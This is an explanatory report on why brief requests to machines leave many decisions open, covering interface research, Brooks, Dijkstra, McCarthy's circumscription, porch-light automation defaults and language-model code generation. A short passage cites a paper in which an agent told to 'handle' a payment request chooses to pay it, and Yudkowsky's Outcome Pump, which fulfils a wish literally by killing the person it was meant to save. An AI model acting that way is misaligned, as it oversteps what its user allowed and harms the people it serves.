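# Why simple requests are hard for machines: programming languages, graphical tools and language models

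## What is the interface problem?

The interface problem is the difficulty of telling a machine what one wants it to do. It arises with programming languages, graphical tools that replace code with diagrams or menus, and language models, which are AI systems that take instructions in ordinary prose. People can often say what they want in a few words, then find that those words are not enough for the machine to do it.

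Suppose someone tells a housemate, "Turn the heating off when nobody's home." The housemate, who leaves last, turns the thermostat down. If it is freezing outside, he leaves a little heat on so that the pipes don't burst, and if a guest is still asleep upstairs, he leaves the thermostat alone, although nobody mentioned pipes or guests. An automatic heating controller cannot follow the same instruction until somebody has defined "nobody" in terms of things the controller can detect, and decided how long the house must stay empty and whether "off" means completely off in freezing weather.

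The *intent* is what the user wants to happen, including conditions the user has not stated or has not yet thought about. In this household, it covers lower bills, intact pipes and a warm guest. The *request* is whatever the user conveys the intent with, which here is a sentence but could also be a diagram or a set of menu choices. A *specification* states what a program must do, precisely enough that somebody can check the program against it. A specification for the heating might be: when none of the three registered phones has been within 100 metres of the house for 20 minutes, set the thermostat to 8 °C; when one of them comes back into range, set it to 19 °C. The *program* is the set of instructions the controller runs to look up the phones' positions, keep the timer and signal the boiler.

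A program can fully meet that specification and still fail the household. If a grandmother visits and nobody has registered her phone, she will sit in a room that is cooling towards 8 °C.

Things can go wrong at several points between the wish and the result. In *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise*, Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues (2023) look at programs that a language model generates from a typed instruction, and they distinguish three gaps. The first is between what the user means and what the user writes, the second is between what the user writes and what the model understands, and the third is between what the user means and what the user needs. They say the third is not specific to AI. The grandmother's case belongs to the third gap, because the household had no intention either way about unregistered phones.

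### The two gulfs

In the 1980s researchers were trying to explain why some interfaces feel direct and others tedious. Their main example of a direct interface was direct manipulation, in which the user acts on pictures of objects on a screen instead of typing commands about them. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) argued that directness depends on the distance between the task in the user's head and the way the interface lets the user carry it out, so it is never a property of the interface alone. The paper described that distance as two gulfs.

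The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what the user wants and what the machine accepts. To remove a word in the text editor vi, the user types "dw", although nothing about the task suggests those letters. An expert quoted in the article insisted that no interface could be more direct, because he thought "delete that word" and his fingers did the rest. Hutchins and colleagues replied that practice had made the gulf easy to cross but no smaller, and that the expert was crediting the editor with work the user had done. An extreme case is what the computer scientist Alan Perlis called the Turing tar-pit, where everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy. The machine accepts only the most primitive operations, so the user has to do all the translation.

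The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the machine did and what the user can tell about it. The article's example is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the present level. The operator can work out the rate from this display, but only by watching for a while, remembering earlier readings and calculating the difference. A second gauge that shows the rate of change makes this unnecessary. The heating controller has the same problem. A family that comes back to a cold house can read 8 °C off the thermostat but can't tell which phone dropped out of range.

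Each gulf contains two distances. *Semantic distance* lies between what the user has in mind and the meanings the interface can express. It depends on whether the user can express the idea at all, and how briefly. *Articulatory distance* lies between the meaning of an expression and its physical form. This distance is short when a user moves a cursor with a mouse, because the hand's movement resembles the cursor's. Both distances depend on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing a single note, because it has a key for middle C, whereas a violinist must find the note on a string. The violin is more direct for vibrato, because a pianist never touches the strings.

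A designer can narrow the gulf of execution by building a language out of the terms of the task, but the language becomes less general. It makes the tasks the designer foresaw easy and may make others impossible. Adding terms to restore generality makes the vocabulary so large that it is hard to learn, which Hutchins and colleagues saw happening in the big Lisp systems and in Unix. The user can also narrow the gulf by learning to think about the task in the system's terms, but a less obvious drawback is that some intentions may then never occur to them.

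Even if an interface closed both gulfs and became invisible, the three authors pointed out, the user would still face the difficulties of the task. Someone who cannot work out what to ask for will complain that the system is hard to use, when the task itself is the problem.

### Difficulty in the task and difficulty in the tool

A year later Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, based a general argument about software on a similar division, Aristotle's distinction between essence and accident (*No Silver Bullet*, Brooks 1986). *Essential difficulty* comes from the task itself, which involves working out which data, relationships and procedures the program needs and making them fit together. *Accidental difficulty* comes from the tools, such as awkward notation or slow machines. ("Accidental" means "not inherent" here, rather than "by chance".) In the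 heating example, deciding how to handle guests is an essential difficulty, while remembering how to write "20 minutes" in the controller's settings is an accidental one.

If *a* is the share of effort that goes into accidental work, a tool that removed all of it would leave 1 − *a* of the effort, so the work could go at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. When *a* is one half, the best possible tool doubles the speed. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks did not believe that so much accidental work was left. High-level programming languages had brought at least a fivefold gain, by the common estimate he cited, because they freed programmers from registers, branches and other machine detail that had never been part of the problem. Later tools could not remove the same detail again. The remaining difficulty, in his phrase, was "deciding what to say, not saying it."

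Brooks argued that deciding what a program should do is hard because clients do not know what they want. They usually do not know which questions need an answer, and they have almost never thought about the problem in the detail a program requires. Even an instruction to make the new system work like the old manual one is too simple, because no client wants exactly that. Much of the detail is also arbitrary, since a program has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. Brooks thought clients could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, so he recommended prototypes. He expected only limited help from mathematical proof, because even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and much of the work is finding mistakes in the specification.

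Brooks did not measure *a*. He believed, from experience, that conceptual work takes most of the time. Job statistics give this claim some indirect support. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a blog post by a computer science teacher, compares two American occupations: the "computer programmer", who writes code to somebody else's design, and the "software developer", who works out what to build and builds it. In 2000 each had about 700,000 workers. By 2019 there were 1.71 million developers and 425,000 programmers. One would expect this shift if tools took over writing code and left people to decide what to build. But employers rename jobs for many reasons, and the data end in 2019, before language models wrote much code.

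Brooks also allowed exceptions. Some programs could already produce a sorting routine, or a solver for certain differential equations, from little more than a statement of the problem. They worked because such problems can be described by a few parameters, many methods for solving them were known, and long analysis had yielded explicit rules for choosing among those methods. A request to sort a list can be short because other people have already worked out nearly everything else about sorting.

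Something similar happened with payroll software, but for a different reason. In the 1950s and 1960s firms refused ready-made payroll packages because their own requirements were too particular, yet by the 1980s they were buying them in large numbers. Brooks thought the packages had changed little and that the falling price of computers explained the shift. The buyer of a $2 million machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, but the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not, and changed the firm's payroll procedures to suit the package. Someone still had to decide how a payroll should run, but it was now the vendor rather than the customer.

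The question for any new interface is whether it makes the task itself easier or only makes the tool easier to use. Voice control would spare the household the controller's menus. It would not settle how to treat the grandmother, an unregistered visitor, unless the manufacturer had already chosen a rule for such visitors or the controller could choose one itself. The household would then no longer have to make that decision, but it would have to check it.

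### Missing abilities and missing decisions

A request can also be hard because the machine is unable to do the thing at all. The webcomic xkcd joked about this in 2014. A man wants an app that checks whether a user is in a national park when they take a photo. The programmer says she needs a few hours, since this only takes a lookup on a digital map. He then wants the app to check whether the photo is of a bird, and she says she will need a research team and five years. Both requests take one short sentence, and to someone outside the field they look equally hard.

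Checking whether a photo shows a bird no longer takes a research team. *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), describes the task as having gone from "PhD-level to trivially easy" and lists several kinds of image model that could do it.

Yet even with a perfect bird recogniser, someone would have to decide what the app should do with a plastic flamingo, a roast chicken or a speck above the horizon. Birdwatchers keeping a list of sightings and children playing a collecting game might want opposite answers. Even the easy national-park check leaves a decision open. If the user stands on a road just outside the boundary and photographs a mountain inside it, the map lookup gives the user's position exactly, but someone still has to decide whether the app should go by where the photographer stood or what the photograph shows.

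In the rest of this report, the interface problem means the problem of these open decisions. It is easy to mistake for a lack of ability, because in both cases the user sees only that the machine did the wrong thing. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the request to a competent stranger with every tool available. The machine lacks an ability if the stranger could finish the job without asking or guessing. But if the stranger would have to ask what the app is for, the request is incomplete, and a more powerful machine would face the same question.

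The two are connected in one way. The housemate managed without asking because he lived in the house and knew about the pipes. A machine that knew enough about households, and about this one, might guess as well as he did. Claims that language models now understand what users want depend largely on that possibility.

### The promise of doing without programmers

The hope that ordinary people will instruct machines without programming is almost as old as programming languages. O'Reilly's *Tool Fantasyland*, an extract from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, traces it to Fortran (short for "Formula Translation"), which was supposed to let scientists simply type in their formulas.

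COBOL, a business data processing language that grew out of a May 1959 meeting at the Pentagon, used English words for its commands, as in "MOVE amount TO total". Jean Sammet, who helped design it, recalled in *The Early History of COBOL* that its designers expected novice programmers to use it and managers to read it.

Fourth-generation languages, which spread in the early 1980s, were meant to let users describe the report or form they wanted without spelling out the steps. Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes the preface of James Martin's book of the same title, which argues that computers had become cheaper than people, so most computers would have to work at least partly without programmers. A British product of 1981 that turned menu choices into code was called The Last One because its creator meant it to be the last program a human would need to write.

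In 1982 the Japanese government committed about ¥57 billion over ten years to the fifth generation, a national project to build machines that would reason in logic and converse in something close to natural language. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that in logic programming, a related method, a person states how the output should relate to the input and the machine works out how to get from one to the other.

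Visual programming languages replace text with graphical elements, such as boxes joined by wires. Hutchins and colleagues illustrated the promise of this approach with a statistical analysis. The user plots one column of data against another by drawing a line from each column to an axis of a graph icon, and has no syntax or command names to learn. In 1984, Alan Kay, a pioneer of graphical computing, had seen in spreadsheets a hint of new styles of programming that would make writing instructions as text obsolete.

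People can make requests of language models in ordinary prose. In *The End of Programming*, an essay that Mohammadi et al. discuss, the computer scientist Matt Welsh compares most of his colleagues to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor and predicts that people will train systems instead of writing programs.

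## Why does one sentence hide so many decisions?

A request as short as "remove duplicates" can leave a machine with a choice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. Someone cleaning up a mailing list wants the first result, while someone looking for customers who ordered only once wants the second.

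According to Lahiri, a typical language model answers with a line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. A user who wanted to remove every copy of a repeated number could rule that program out by writing a *postcondition*, a checkable statement that must be true of a program's result. Lahiri's postcondition requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result. The answer [1,2,3,4] fails the first requirement because the original list contains two 2s. Lahiri would like AI systems to draft such statements from a user's prose, a task called intent formalization.

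On a list with no repeats, the two programs return the same thing, so a user could try the function for some time without noticing that anything was undecided. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, treat a request as a set of feasible programs, one of which the user intended, and count two programs as the same reading if both give the same output on every test input. One of their examples is a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. This could mean the largest whole number, the largest number of either type or the text that comes last in alphabetical order. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning programs for the largest number of either type, but the correct answer in the tests that came with the exercise was the largest whole number.

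### Eight choices about a porch light

Household wishes leave even more open than programming exercises do. "Turn on the porch light when I get home after dark" sounds complete, yet it leaves at least eight questions:

1. Does only the speaker's arrival count, or does anyone's in the household?
2. If somebody is already home, does the light still come on for the next person?
3. Does "home" begin at the front gate or at the end of the street?
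4. Is it enough to drive past, or must the person stay for a minute or two?
5. Does "dark" begin at sunset, or later, when the sky has lost its light?
6. Does "after dark" last until midnight or until sunrise?
7. Does the light go off by itself?
8. If the speaker gets home in daylight, should the light come on at nightfall?

The makers of home-automation products must either ask the user these questions or settle them with a *default*, the choice a machine makes when the request leaves a decision open. Home Assistant, a free program for running a house's lights and appliances, does both. According to Home Assistant's *Zone entered*, the user picks the place and the people or phones to watch. The user can also choose whether the rule applies to each arrival, only the first, or only the moment when everyone is in, and how long people must stay. By default, each arrival counts and nobody has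 to stay for any length of time. "Home" starts out as a circle with a radius of 100 metres, according to Home Assistant's *Zone*. On many streets that circle includes several neighbours' houses, so the software doesn't register an arrival when someone walks back from dinner next door.

Apple's menu for the same job is shorter. *Home automation triggers in Shortcuts on iPhone or iPad* lists the arrival of anyone or the first person, a location, and four choices of time, including "At night".

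Someone has to decide what "dark" means, because the sky stays light for a while after sunset, and how long depends on the season and the latitude. Home Assistant's *Sun* recommends using the sun's angle and suggests 4 degrees below the horizon as a practical setting for outdoor lights. Home Assistant's *It is evening twilight* lists three stages of twilight, which end when the sun is 6, 12 and 18 degrees below the horizon. Home Assistant's *It is night* describes a ready-made condition that holds only when the sun is at least 18 degrees below the horizon. In London the midsummer sun sinks only about 15 degrees below the horizon, so a porch light that waited for this condition would stay off for weeks.

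Specifying when the night ends can also cause trouble. In the blog post *Sun in Home Assistant*, a parent whose children often wake at night describes trying to make a corridor light come on around sunset and go off at 00:59. The parent joined the conditions "after sunset" and "before 00:59" with "and", and the light never came on. The software treated "after sunset" as the hours from sunset to midnight and "before 00:59" as the first 59 minutes of the day, so the two conditions were never true at the same time. The rule worked once the parent replaced "and" with "or". In the forum thread *Sunset/sunrise condition does not work when configured together*, another user had a hall light that worked after sunset but only until midnight, and suspected a bug.

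Apple's *Create scenes and automations with the Home app* gives the example of lights that turn off an hour after the user arrives. The Ambient's *We'll get you familiar with the tools for your Apple smart home* notes that the turn-off setting starts at "Never" and suggests a couple of minutes for a porch light. The eighth question arises because a rule that reacts to an event, such as an arrival, doesn't check for a state, such as already being indoors. The ready-made version in Home Assistant's *Presence-based lights* handles both with three rules: lights fade in at sunset if people are home, come on when people arrive later, and go off when everyone has left.

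These choices also affect one another, even when each looks sensible by itself. One of Home Assistant's examples turns on a hallway light "when anyone gets home". The rule is set to start when the first of two people, Nina and Alex, arrives, and to turn on the light only if the sun is down. Suppose Alex gets home at four in the afternoon, while the sun is still up. The rule starts but leaves the light off. Because it responds only to the first arrival, it cannot start again until the house has been empty, so the light also stays off when Nina arrives at nine in the evening.

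If each of the eight questions had only two answers, the sentence would fit 2⁸ = 256 programs. Suppose a machine picks a default answer to every question, and each default has a 90% chance of being what the user wants, independently of the others. Then the chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If each default has a 99% chance of being right, the figure rises to about 92%. To reach 95%, the machine would need defaults that are each right about 99.4% of the time.

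The independence assumption matters a lot when each default is right only 90% of the time. If all eight defaults fail for the same unusual households, the chance that all eight are right rises to 90%. If each fails for a different tenth of households, the chance drops to 20%. When each default is right 99% of the time, the range is only 92% to 99%, so the assumption changes little.

The calculation is also based on a user who cares about all eight answers. The first two questions don't matter to someone who lives alone, and the one about midnight doesn't matter to someone who is always home by eleven. If only three of the choices matter to a particular user, defaults that are each right 90% of the time will get all three right 73% of the time.

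### How a good listener narrows the choice

A friend who heard the porch-light request would probably get most of it right without asking eight questions. The inference the friend makes can be written as a rule of probability:

P(program | request, context) ∝ P(request | program, context) × P(program | context)

The left side is the probability that the user wants a particular program, given the request and the situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener calculates the right side for every candidate program, then scales the results to add up to one.

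P(program | context) is the probability that someone in this situation would want that program, before they make a request. Few people want a porch light that turns on the first time they come home and then stays on day and night, so that program starts with a low probability even though it fits the request.

P(request | program, context) is the probability that a person who wanted that program would have used those words. A listener can use it to learn from what the speaker could have said but didn't. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (2017), a listener must interpret an instruction that fits both a short path through a room and a longer one to the sofa. A speaker who meant the longer path could more easily have said "go to the sofa", so the speaker probably meant the short one.

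The same reasoning works when the user gives an example instead of a description. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024), which takes the method from Frank and Goodman (2012), a user shows a machine the string 01 and wants it to find a pattern. Two patterns fit. Both start with one or more 0s, but the strict one ends with exactly one 1, while the loose one allows any number of 1s after the 0s, including none.

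*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) sets out the calculation in three steps, which are easy to follow if the user can show only 01 or 0 and the two patterns are equally likely beforehand:

- A literal listener who sees 01 gives each pattern a probability of one half. One who sees 0 is certain of the loose pattern, because the strict one requires a 1.
- A speaker chooses examples in proportion to how well they would work on that literal listener. Someone who wants the loose pattern therefore shows 0 two thirds of the time and 01 one third of the time. Someone who wants the strict pattern can only show 01.
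- A listener who knows this compares 1 with 1/3 on seeing 01, and gives the strict pattern a probability of 75%.

In the porch-light request, the word "I" carries information in the same way. Suppose that 60% of people in shared houses want the light for everybody and 40% want it only for themselves. Suppose also that 95% of those who want it only for themselves say "when I get home", while 30% of the others say it because they are thinking of their own cold walk from the car. Since 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 and 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, hearing "I" raises the probability that the speaker wants the light only for themselves from 40% to 68%. Acting on that reading is better than guessing, but it still gives about one such speaker in three a light that doesn't come on for the rest of the family.

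### Where the open decisions come from

Some decisions are open because words have several readings, as with "duplicates", "maximum" and "dark". *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes this *ambiguity*, which is a property of the language, from the wider condition of *underspecification*, in which the words and the context together still fit several courses of action. In the paper's example, a user tells an *agent*, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it or show it to the user and ask, and it chooses to pay. If the user had said the day before that all such requests should be paid, "handle" would have been enough.

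Other decisions are open because the user has left out a condition, expecting any listener to know it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) collected such requests in *Implicit Intelligence*. "Delete old documents to free up space" is not meant to include files that belong to a current project or have no backup. Someone who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" at a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built 205 such requests into simulated settings where an agent could discover the missing condition, for example by checking the backups. The best of the 16 models they tested met every requirement in 48.3% of the cases. This figure does not show how often ordinary requests go wrong, because they kept only cases that at least one leading model had failed.

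A user who knows what they want may still be unable to list the exceptions, because the list has no end. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. A rule that a rowboat will get someone across a river has to require that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that none of them are broken, and that the oars fit the rowlocks. With enough such conditions, the rule becomes almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of more.

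McCarthy imagined giving a puzzle to an inventive dunce. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The dunce suggests walking upstream to a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add all these exclusions to the puzzle, since people solve it without them.

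His own remedy, *circumscription*, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. It assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that the known facts force to have it. If F(P) stands for the facts about a property P, and Φ for any other property, the rule is:

F(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

Under this rule, if everything with property Φ also has property P, and all the facts about P would also hold for Φ, then nothing else has property P. Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. If Φ means "is A, B or C", it follows that there are no other blocks. For the rowboat, P is "prevents the boat from being used". If the facts don't imply a leak or a missing oar, we can conclude that nothing prevents the boat's use, but we must withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the boat leaks. This can't happen in ordinary logic, where a conclusion that follows from some facts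 still follows when more are added.

McCarthy added that circumscription is safer in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies, than on a real riverbank, where its result is only a hypothesis. He also doubted that probabilities could replace it. People think of the ordinary crossing first, he argued, and never list sea monsters and assign them probabilities. This limits the listener's formula, which can only rank programs that someone or something has already listed. The formula may describe what a good guess is without explaining how anyone arrives at one.

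Finally, users have no view on some decisions until they see a result. Lahiri describes a user who asks for the shared elements of two lists. The user accepts [2,3] as the answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], then rejects [2,2] as the answer for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. Only the second pair contains repeats, and the user may never have thought about how to handle them before. In the forum thread *Lights On When Arriving Home*, one contributor had to "play around with the value" of the sun's angle before settling on lights that come on when the sun is slightly below the horizon. A listener might have predicted that preference from other people's settings, but could not have learned it by asking, because the contributor did not have it yet.

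### The Outcome Pump

A machine that can only switch a lamp does little harm when it makes a bad choice about something the request left open. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that could bring about almost anything. Someone in a wheelchair is watching a building burn with their mother inside. They own an Outcome Pump, which uses a small time machine to reset time repeatedly until a specified outcome occurs. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so its owner holds up a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

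The owner could forbid explosions, but then their mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new exclusion leaves other bad outcomes possible. The pump also has a regret button, and it avoids futures in which the owner presses it. This safeguard fails if a burning beam kills the owner before they can reach the button.

Yudkowsky's argument holds even if the machine is neither stupid nor malicious. A short request specifies one feature of the outcome, here distance, and in every plan the speaker is likely to imagine, more distance makes the mother safer. The device considers far more plans, and in many of them she ends up far away but dead. The speaker can't exclude these plans beforehand, because options like blowing up the building are so unacceptable that they never come to mind. A general principle won't fit into the request either. The speaker cares about the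 mother's life, health and state of mind, and to some degree about the family dog and anyone who might die saving her. Which of these concerns will matter depends on the plan, which the speaker doesn't know. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A complete description of a person's values would be finite but could be very long. A device that already shared those values would be safe, and nobody would need to make a wish.

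Most of McCarthy's exceptions, such as a missing oar, make a plan fail, but the explosion fulfills the request as worded. More capable machines can deal with missing oars, but they also find more ways to satisfy a badly worded request. In 2024, after the essay had become part of a dispute about language models, Yudkowsky added a note saying that it is about the complexity of human values and makes no claim about what an AI could understand or predict.

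### What people can leave unsaid

Yet people make short requests of each other all day and seldom regret it. A firefighter who hears "Get my mother out!" doesn't need to be told not to use an explosion, because the firefighter would already rule out nearly everything on a full list of exclusions. The speaker only has to indicate one plan among those a decent person might carry out. In the formula's terms, the Outcome Pump has no P(program | context). It knows nothing about what its owner wants except the distance setting, whereas the firefighter gives plans that kill the mother almost no probability even before hearing the request.

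The saving can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a request about a porch light involves eight such choices, all independent, it has to supply eight bits. If context makes one answer to each question 90% likely, only about 3.8 bits remain. At 99%, only about 0.65 bits remain, so eleven words can be nearly enough.

Much of the shared context comes from conventions people learned long before they spoke to the machine. Nobody has to explain that a porch light is for seeing the steps, or that a puzzle about a boat excludes helicopters. Default settings work similarly. The designers of Home Assistant chose the 100-metre circle once, and most households never need to think about it.

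This reply answers Yudkowsky for ordinary requests to a listener with ordinary human knowledge. It is weaker where the two sides follow different conventions. The parent with the corridor light meant what any other parent would by "after sunset", but the software applied a different definition. The reply is also weaker for plans nobody has tried, such as the Outcome Pump's, because people learned their conventions from familiar cases. Yudkowsky accepts that a short request would be safe with a listener who shared all of the speaker's standards. The remaining dispute is over how much a machine must share before short requests are safe enough, which depends partly on how much harm a mistake does. If a machine fills in eight independent defaults, each right for 99% of households, it still gets something wrong for about one household in thirteen. Somebody who fumbles for the keys under a dark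 porch light can change the setting the next day, but old documents deleted without a backup can't be recovered.

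## Would plain language be easier than code?

People get by with short requests because they share so much already, and instructing machines in everyday language would spare them from learning a programming language. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra nevertheless argued against the idea in a short note from the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. A natural language is one that people grow up speaking, such as English or Dutch. A formal language, such as algebra or Python, has fixed rules for what counts as a proper expression and what each expression means.

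### Dijkstra's objection

Users had long complained that computers followed instructions containing obvious mistakes. In machine code, the numerical instructions that the first programmers wrote, a slip usually produced another valid instruction, which the machine carried out. High-level languages have more rules, so many slips now break one and produce an error message instead of a wrong answer. Dijkstra thought this was a significant improvement, although he noticed that some people found an error message they couldn't ignore more annoying than a wrong result.

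Ordinary language gives less protection against nonsense than formal notation does. The sentence "twice a number plus three is eleven" could mean 2*x* + 3 = 11, which makes the number 4, or 2(*x* + 3) = 11, which makes it 2.5. Anyone who writes it in symbols has to choose, and other people can then check each line of the working by a few simple rules, without asking what *x* stands for. In English, a writer can go on for several more sentences without choosing, and all of them will sound sensible. Dijkstra described the "naturalness" of our native tongues as the ease with which we can use them to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

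His evidence came from the history of mathematics. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained a matter of words and pictures, that algebra in the Islamic world died when its practitioners went back to words, and that European mathematics advanced thanks to the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. That is a lot of history to attribute to one cause, but he was surely right that schoolchildren now solve problems that once took a genius, and that notation is a large part of the reason.

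Supporters of plain language assumed that the amount of work was fixed, so whatever the machine took on, the person would be spared. Dijkstra replied that cooperating across an interface is also work, and that changing the interface can add to it on both sides. Suppose a company drops its order form and has customers write letters instead. The clerk has to search each letter for the size and delivery address, and a customer who forgot to give the size has to write again.

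Dijkstra ended his essay with a "gut feeling" that machines programmed in people's native languages "are as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

The argument from notation is sound, but it covers less than it seems to. A formal language makes the writer choose one meaning and rules out some kinds of nonsense, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen meaning is the right one. The parent's condition for the corridor light followed the rules of the software's notation but could never be true, and both programs for removing duplicates from a list are valid Python.

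### Hard to make, hard to use

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in plain language would be hard to make and hard to use. Language models are direct evidence only about how hard they are to make.

Biermann and Ballard (1980), in *Toward Natural Language Computation*, described a system that let a person do limited programming in English at a computer terminal. They thought careful design could overcome some of the critics' objections and that others might be wrong. Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, an IBM study, was more pessimistic, and wrote that a machine able to work out the implications of everything people typed would come "well in the future, if at all".

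Programming in plain language did become possible about four decades later. Someone who has never programmed can now describe a small program in a paragraph and get one that runs. Dijkstra was right that this would be difficult, but the difficulty fell on the people building the systems, and they have largely overcome it. The language model still produces code in a formal language, and a computer executes that code as literally as any other.

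Such a machine could still be hard to use. A person might easily get a program out of a model but find it very hard to get the program they wanted. Testing whether the machine is easy to use requires looking at what people write when they are free to use their own words, and at what the listener then has to do.

### Code that looks like English

Designers first kept the formal language but took its vocabulary from English, which was easier than building a machine that could understand English.

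COBOL's "MOVE amount TO total" is easy to read but also easy to misunderstand. In English, moving something removes it from where it was, but COBOL copies the amount and leaves the original unchanged. It also overwrites the old total, when a bookkeeper might have expected it to add the amount.

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, reads even more smoothly. A personnel clerk who wants employees over 50 earning more than $8 an hour can write:

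`SELECT name FROM employees WHERE wage > 8 AND age > 50`

Most people could say roughly what that line does without having seen SQL before, but writing the next one is harder. *Human Tutorial Instruction in the Raw* (Gil, 2015), a survey of research on how people teach procedures, gives the request "Find the customers that are located in California and Nevada". Someone who uses that "and" in SQL asks for customers whose one address is in both states, and gets an empty list with no error message. This is the same mistake as in the corridor-light example. According to Gil, people with a lot of experience in formal logic make the same kinds of mistake when the query is complex.

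AppleScript, Apple's language for automating a Mac, allows commands such as `tell application "Finder" to empty the trash`. In *How Scripting Misses the Mark* (Communications of the ACM), Jeremy Roschelle, who has a computer science degree from MIT, complains of painful hours spent guessing and debugging in languages like this. AppleScript's variables often have types, such as text or number, and a script may fail until the writer converts one type into another. AppleScript shows a variable's value but often not its type, so the writer has to guess which conversion is missing. The English wording hides the concept of type, which the writer needs to understand. Roschelle would prefer a language that makes its concepts visible, and he admires Boxer, a teaching language from the 1980s in which a variable is a labelled box on the screen and changing the number in the box changes the variable.

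Reading is easier than writing because a reader only has to recognise a meaning, while a writer has to produce the exact wording the language accepts. People rarely agree on wording. Gil cites research in which fewer than a dozen people in a thousand came up with the word the designers had chosen for a particular computer command. A language that looks like English may make this worse, since users are tempted to try other English that ought to work.

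Plain language also makes programs easier to read only up to a point. In experiments for the thesis *Natural Versus Computer Languages*, people understood programs better in English than in Pascal, a teaching language of the period, when the program's structure was no more than two levels deep, but did better with Pascal when it was deeper. Pascal also helped them work out the details of an unfamiliar program, while English helped with details only if they already knew the program. When Curtis and colleagues compared ways of documenting programs, they found prose the weakest format.

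Language models have almost completely removed the wording problem. They accept "bin", "delete", "get rid of" and most misspellings of all three. Having to use the exact words a machine expected was a large source of what Brooks called accidental difficulty. But language models still receive only what the writer put into words.

### What fourteen students left out

Miller wanted to know how much that is. He paid 14 college students, all unfamiliar with computers, to imagine that they were file clerks in a personnel office. The first of their three files gave each employee's hourly wage, hours worked and savings deduction, the second gave the employee number, age and marital status, and the third gave the job title, year of hiring and supervisor's rating. The first two were in alphabetical order, but the third was in order of employee number, so a clerk who had only a name had to look up the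 number before finding the job title.

The students had to write instructions for somebody else, such as a new clerk, with one step on each line. Miller asked for detail, especially about how to make decisions, and required at least five steps. The students complained that the problems were straightforward and needed little explanation. They began typing almost at once and hardly revised anything. Miller then counted the necessary actions they had left out.

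| What the new clerk had to do | Average length (words) | Actions left out by all 14 students |
|---|---|---|
| List photographers rated "superior" | 68 | 1 |
| List people earning over $8 an hour and aged over 50 | 83 | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with 20 or more years of experience | 95 | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 or more, together with unmarried people earning less than $6 | 145 | 54 |
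| List the wages due for the last pay period | 94 | 17 |
| Enter a new employee in the files | 137 | 16 |

The first two rows count against Dijkstra's view. Given a simple task, people with no training wrote nearly complete instructions in plain English. The fourth row fits his view better. Length alone doesn't explain its gaps, because the instructions for entering a new employee were almost as long and had fewer than a third as many. In the fourth task the students most often forgot to go through the employee numbers. In the wages task they tended to leave out looking up the hourly rate, or multiplying it by the hours, presumably because "work out the wages" felt like a single action.

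Nobody wrote a full conditional, which says what to do if a test succeeds and what to do if it fails. Nobody declared their data either, as a programmer does by stating that "age" will be a whole number. Steps that control the order of work, such as repeating or stopping, made up 9% of the actions in the four search tasks and 3% in the other two, compared with 22% in a collection of FORTRAN programs by Stanford students. A reader would need information from outside the step to understand 42% of the references to data, such as "the list" or "his record".

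The instructions also came in a different order. Miller made up an example about packing Christmas decorations. His program begins with the closing time, the number of boxes and the number of balls in each box, then checks that the ball is red, large and unbroken. The instruction to pack it comes last, inside three loops and three tests. His plain version starts with packing large red decorations twelve to a box and adds the rest as qualifications, ending with the warning to pack only unbroken ones. A helper who carried out each sentence before reading the next would already have packed many broken decorations before reaching that warning.

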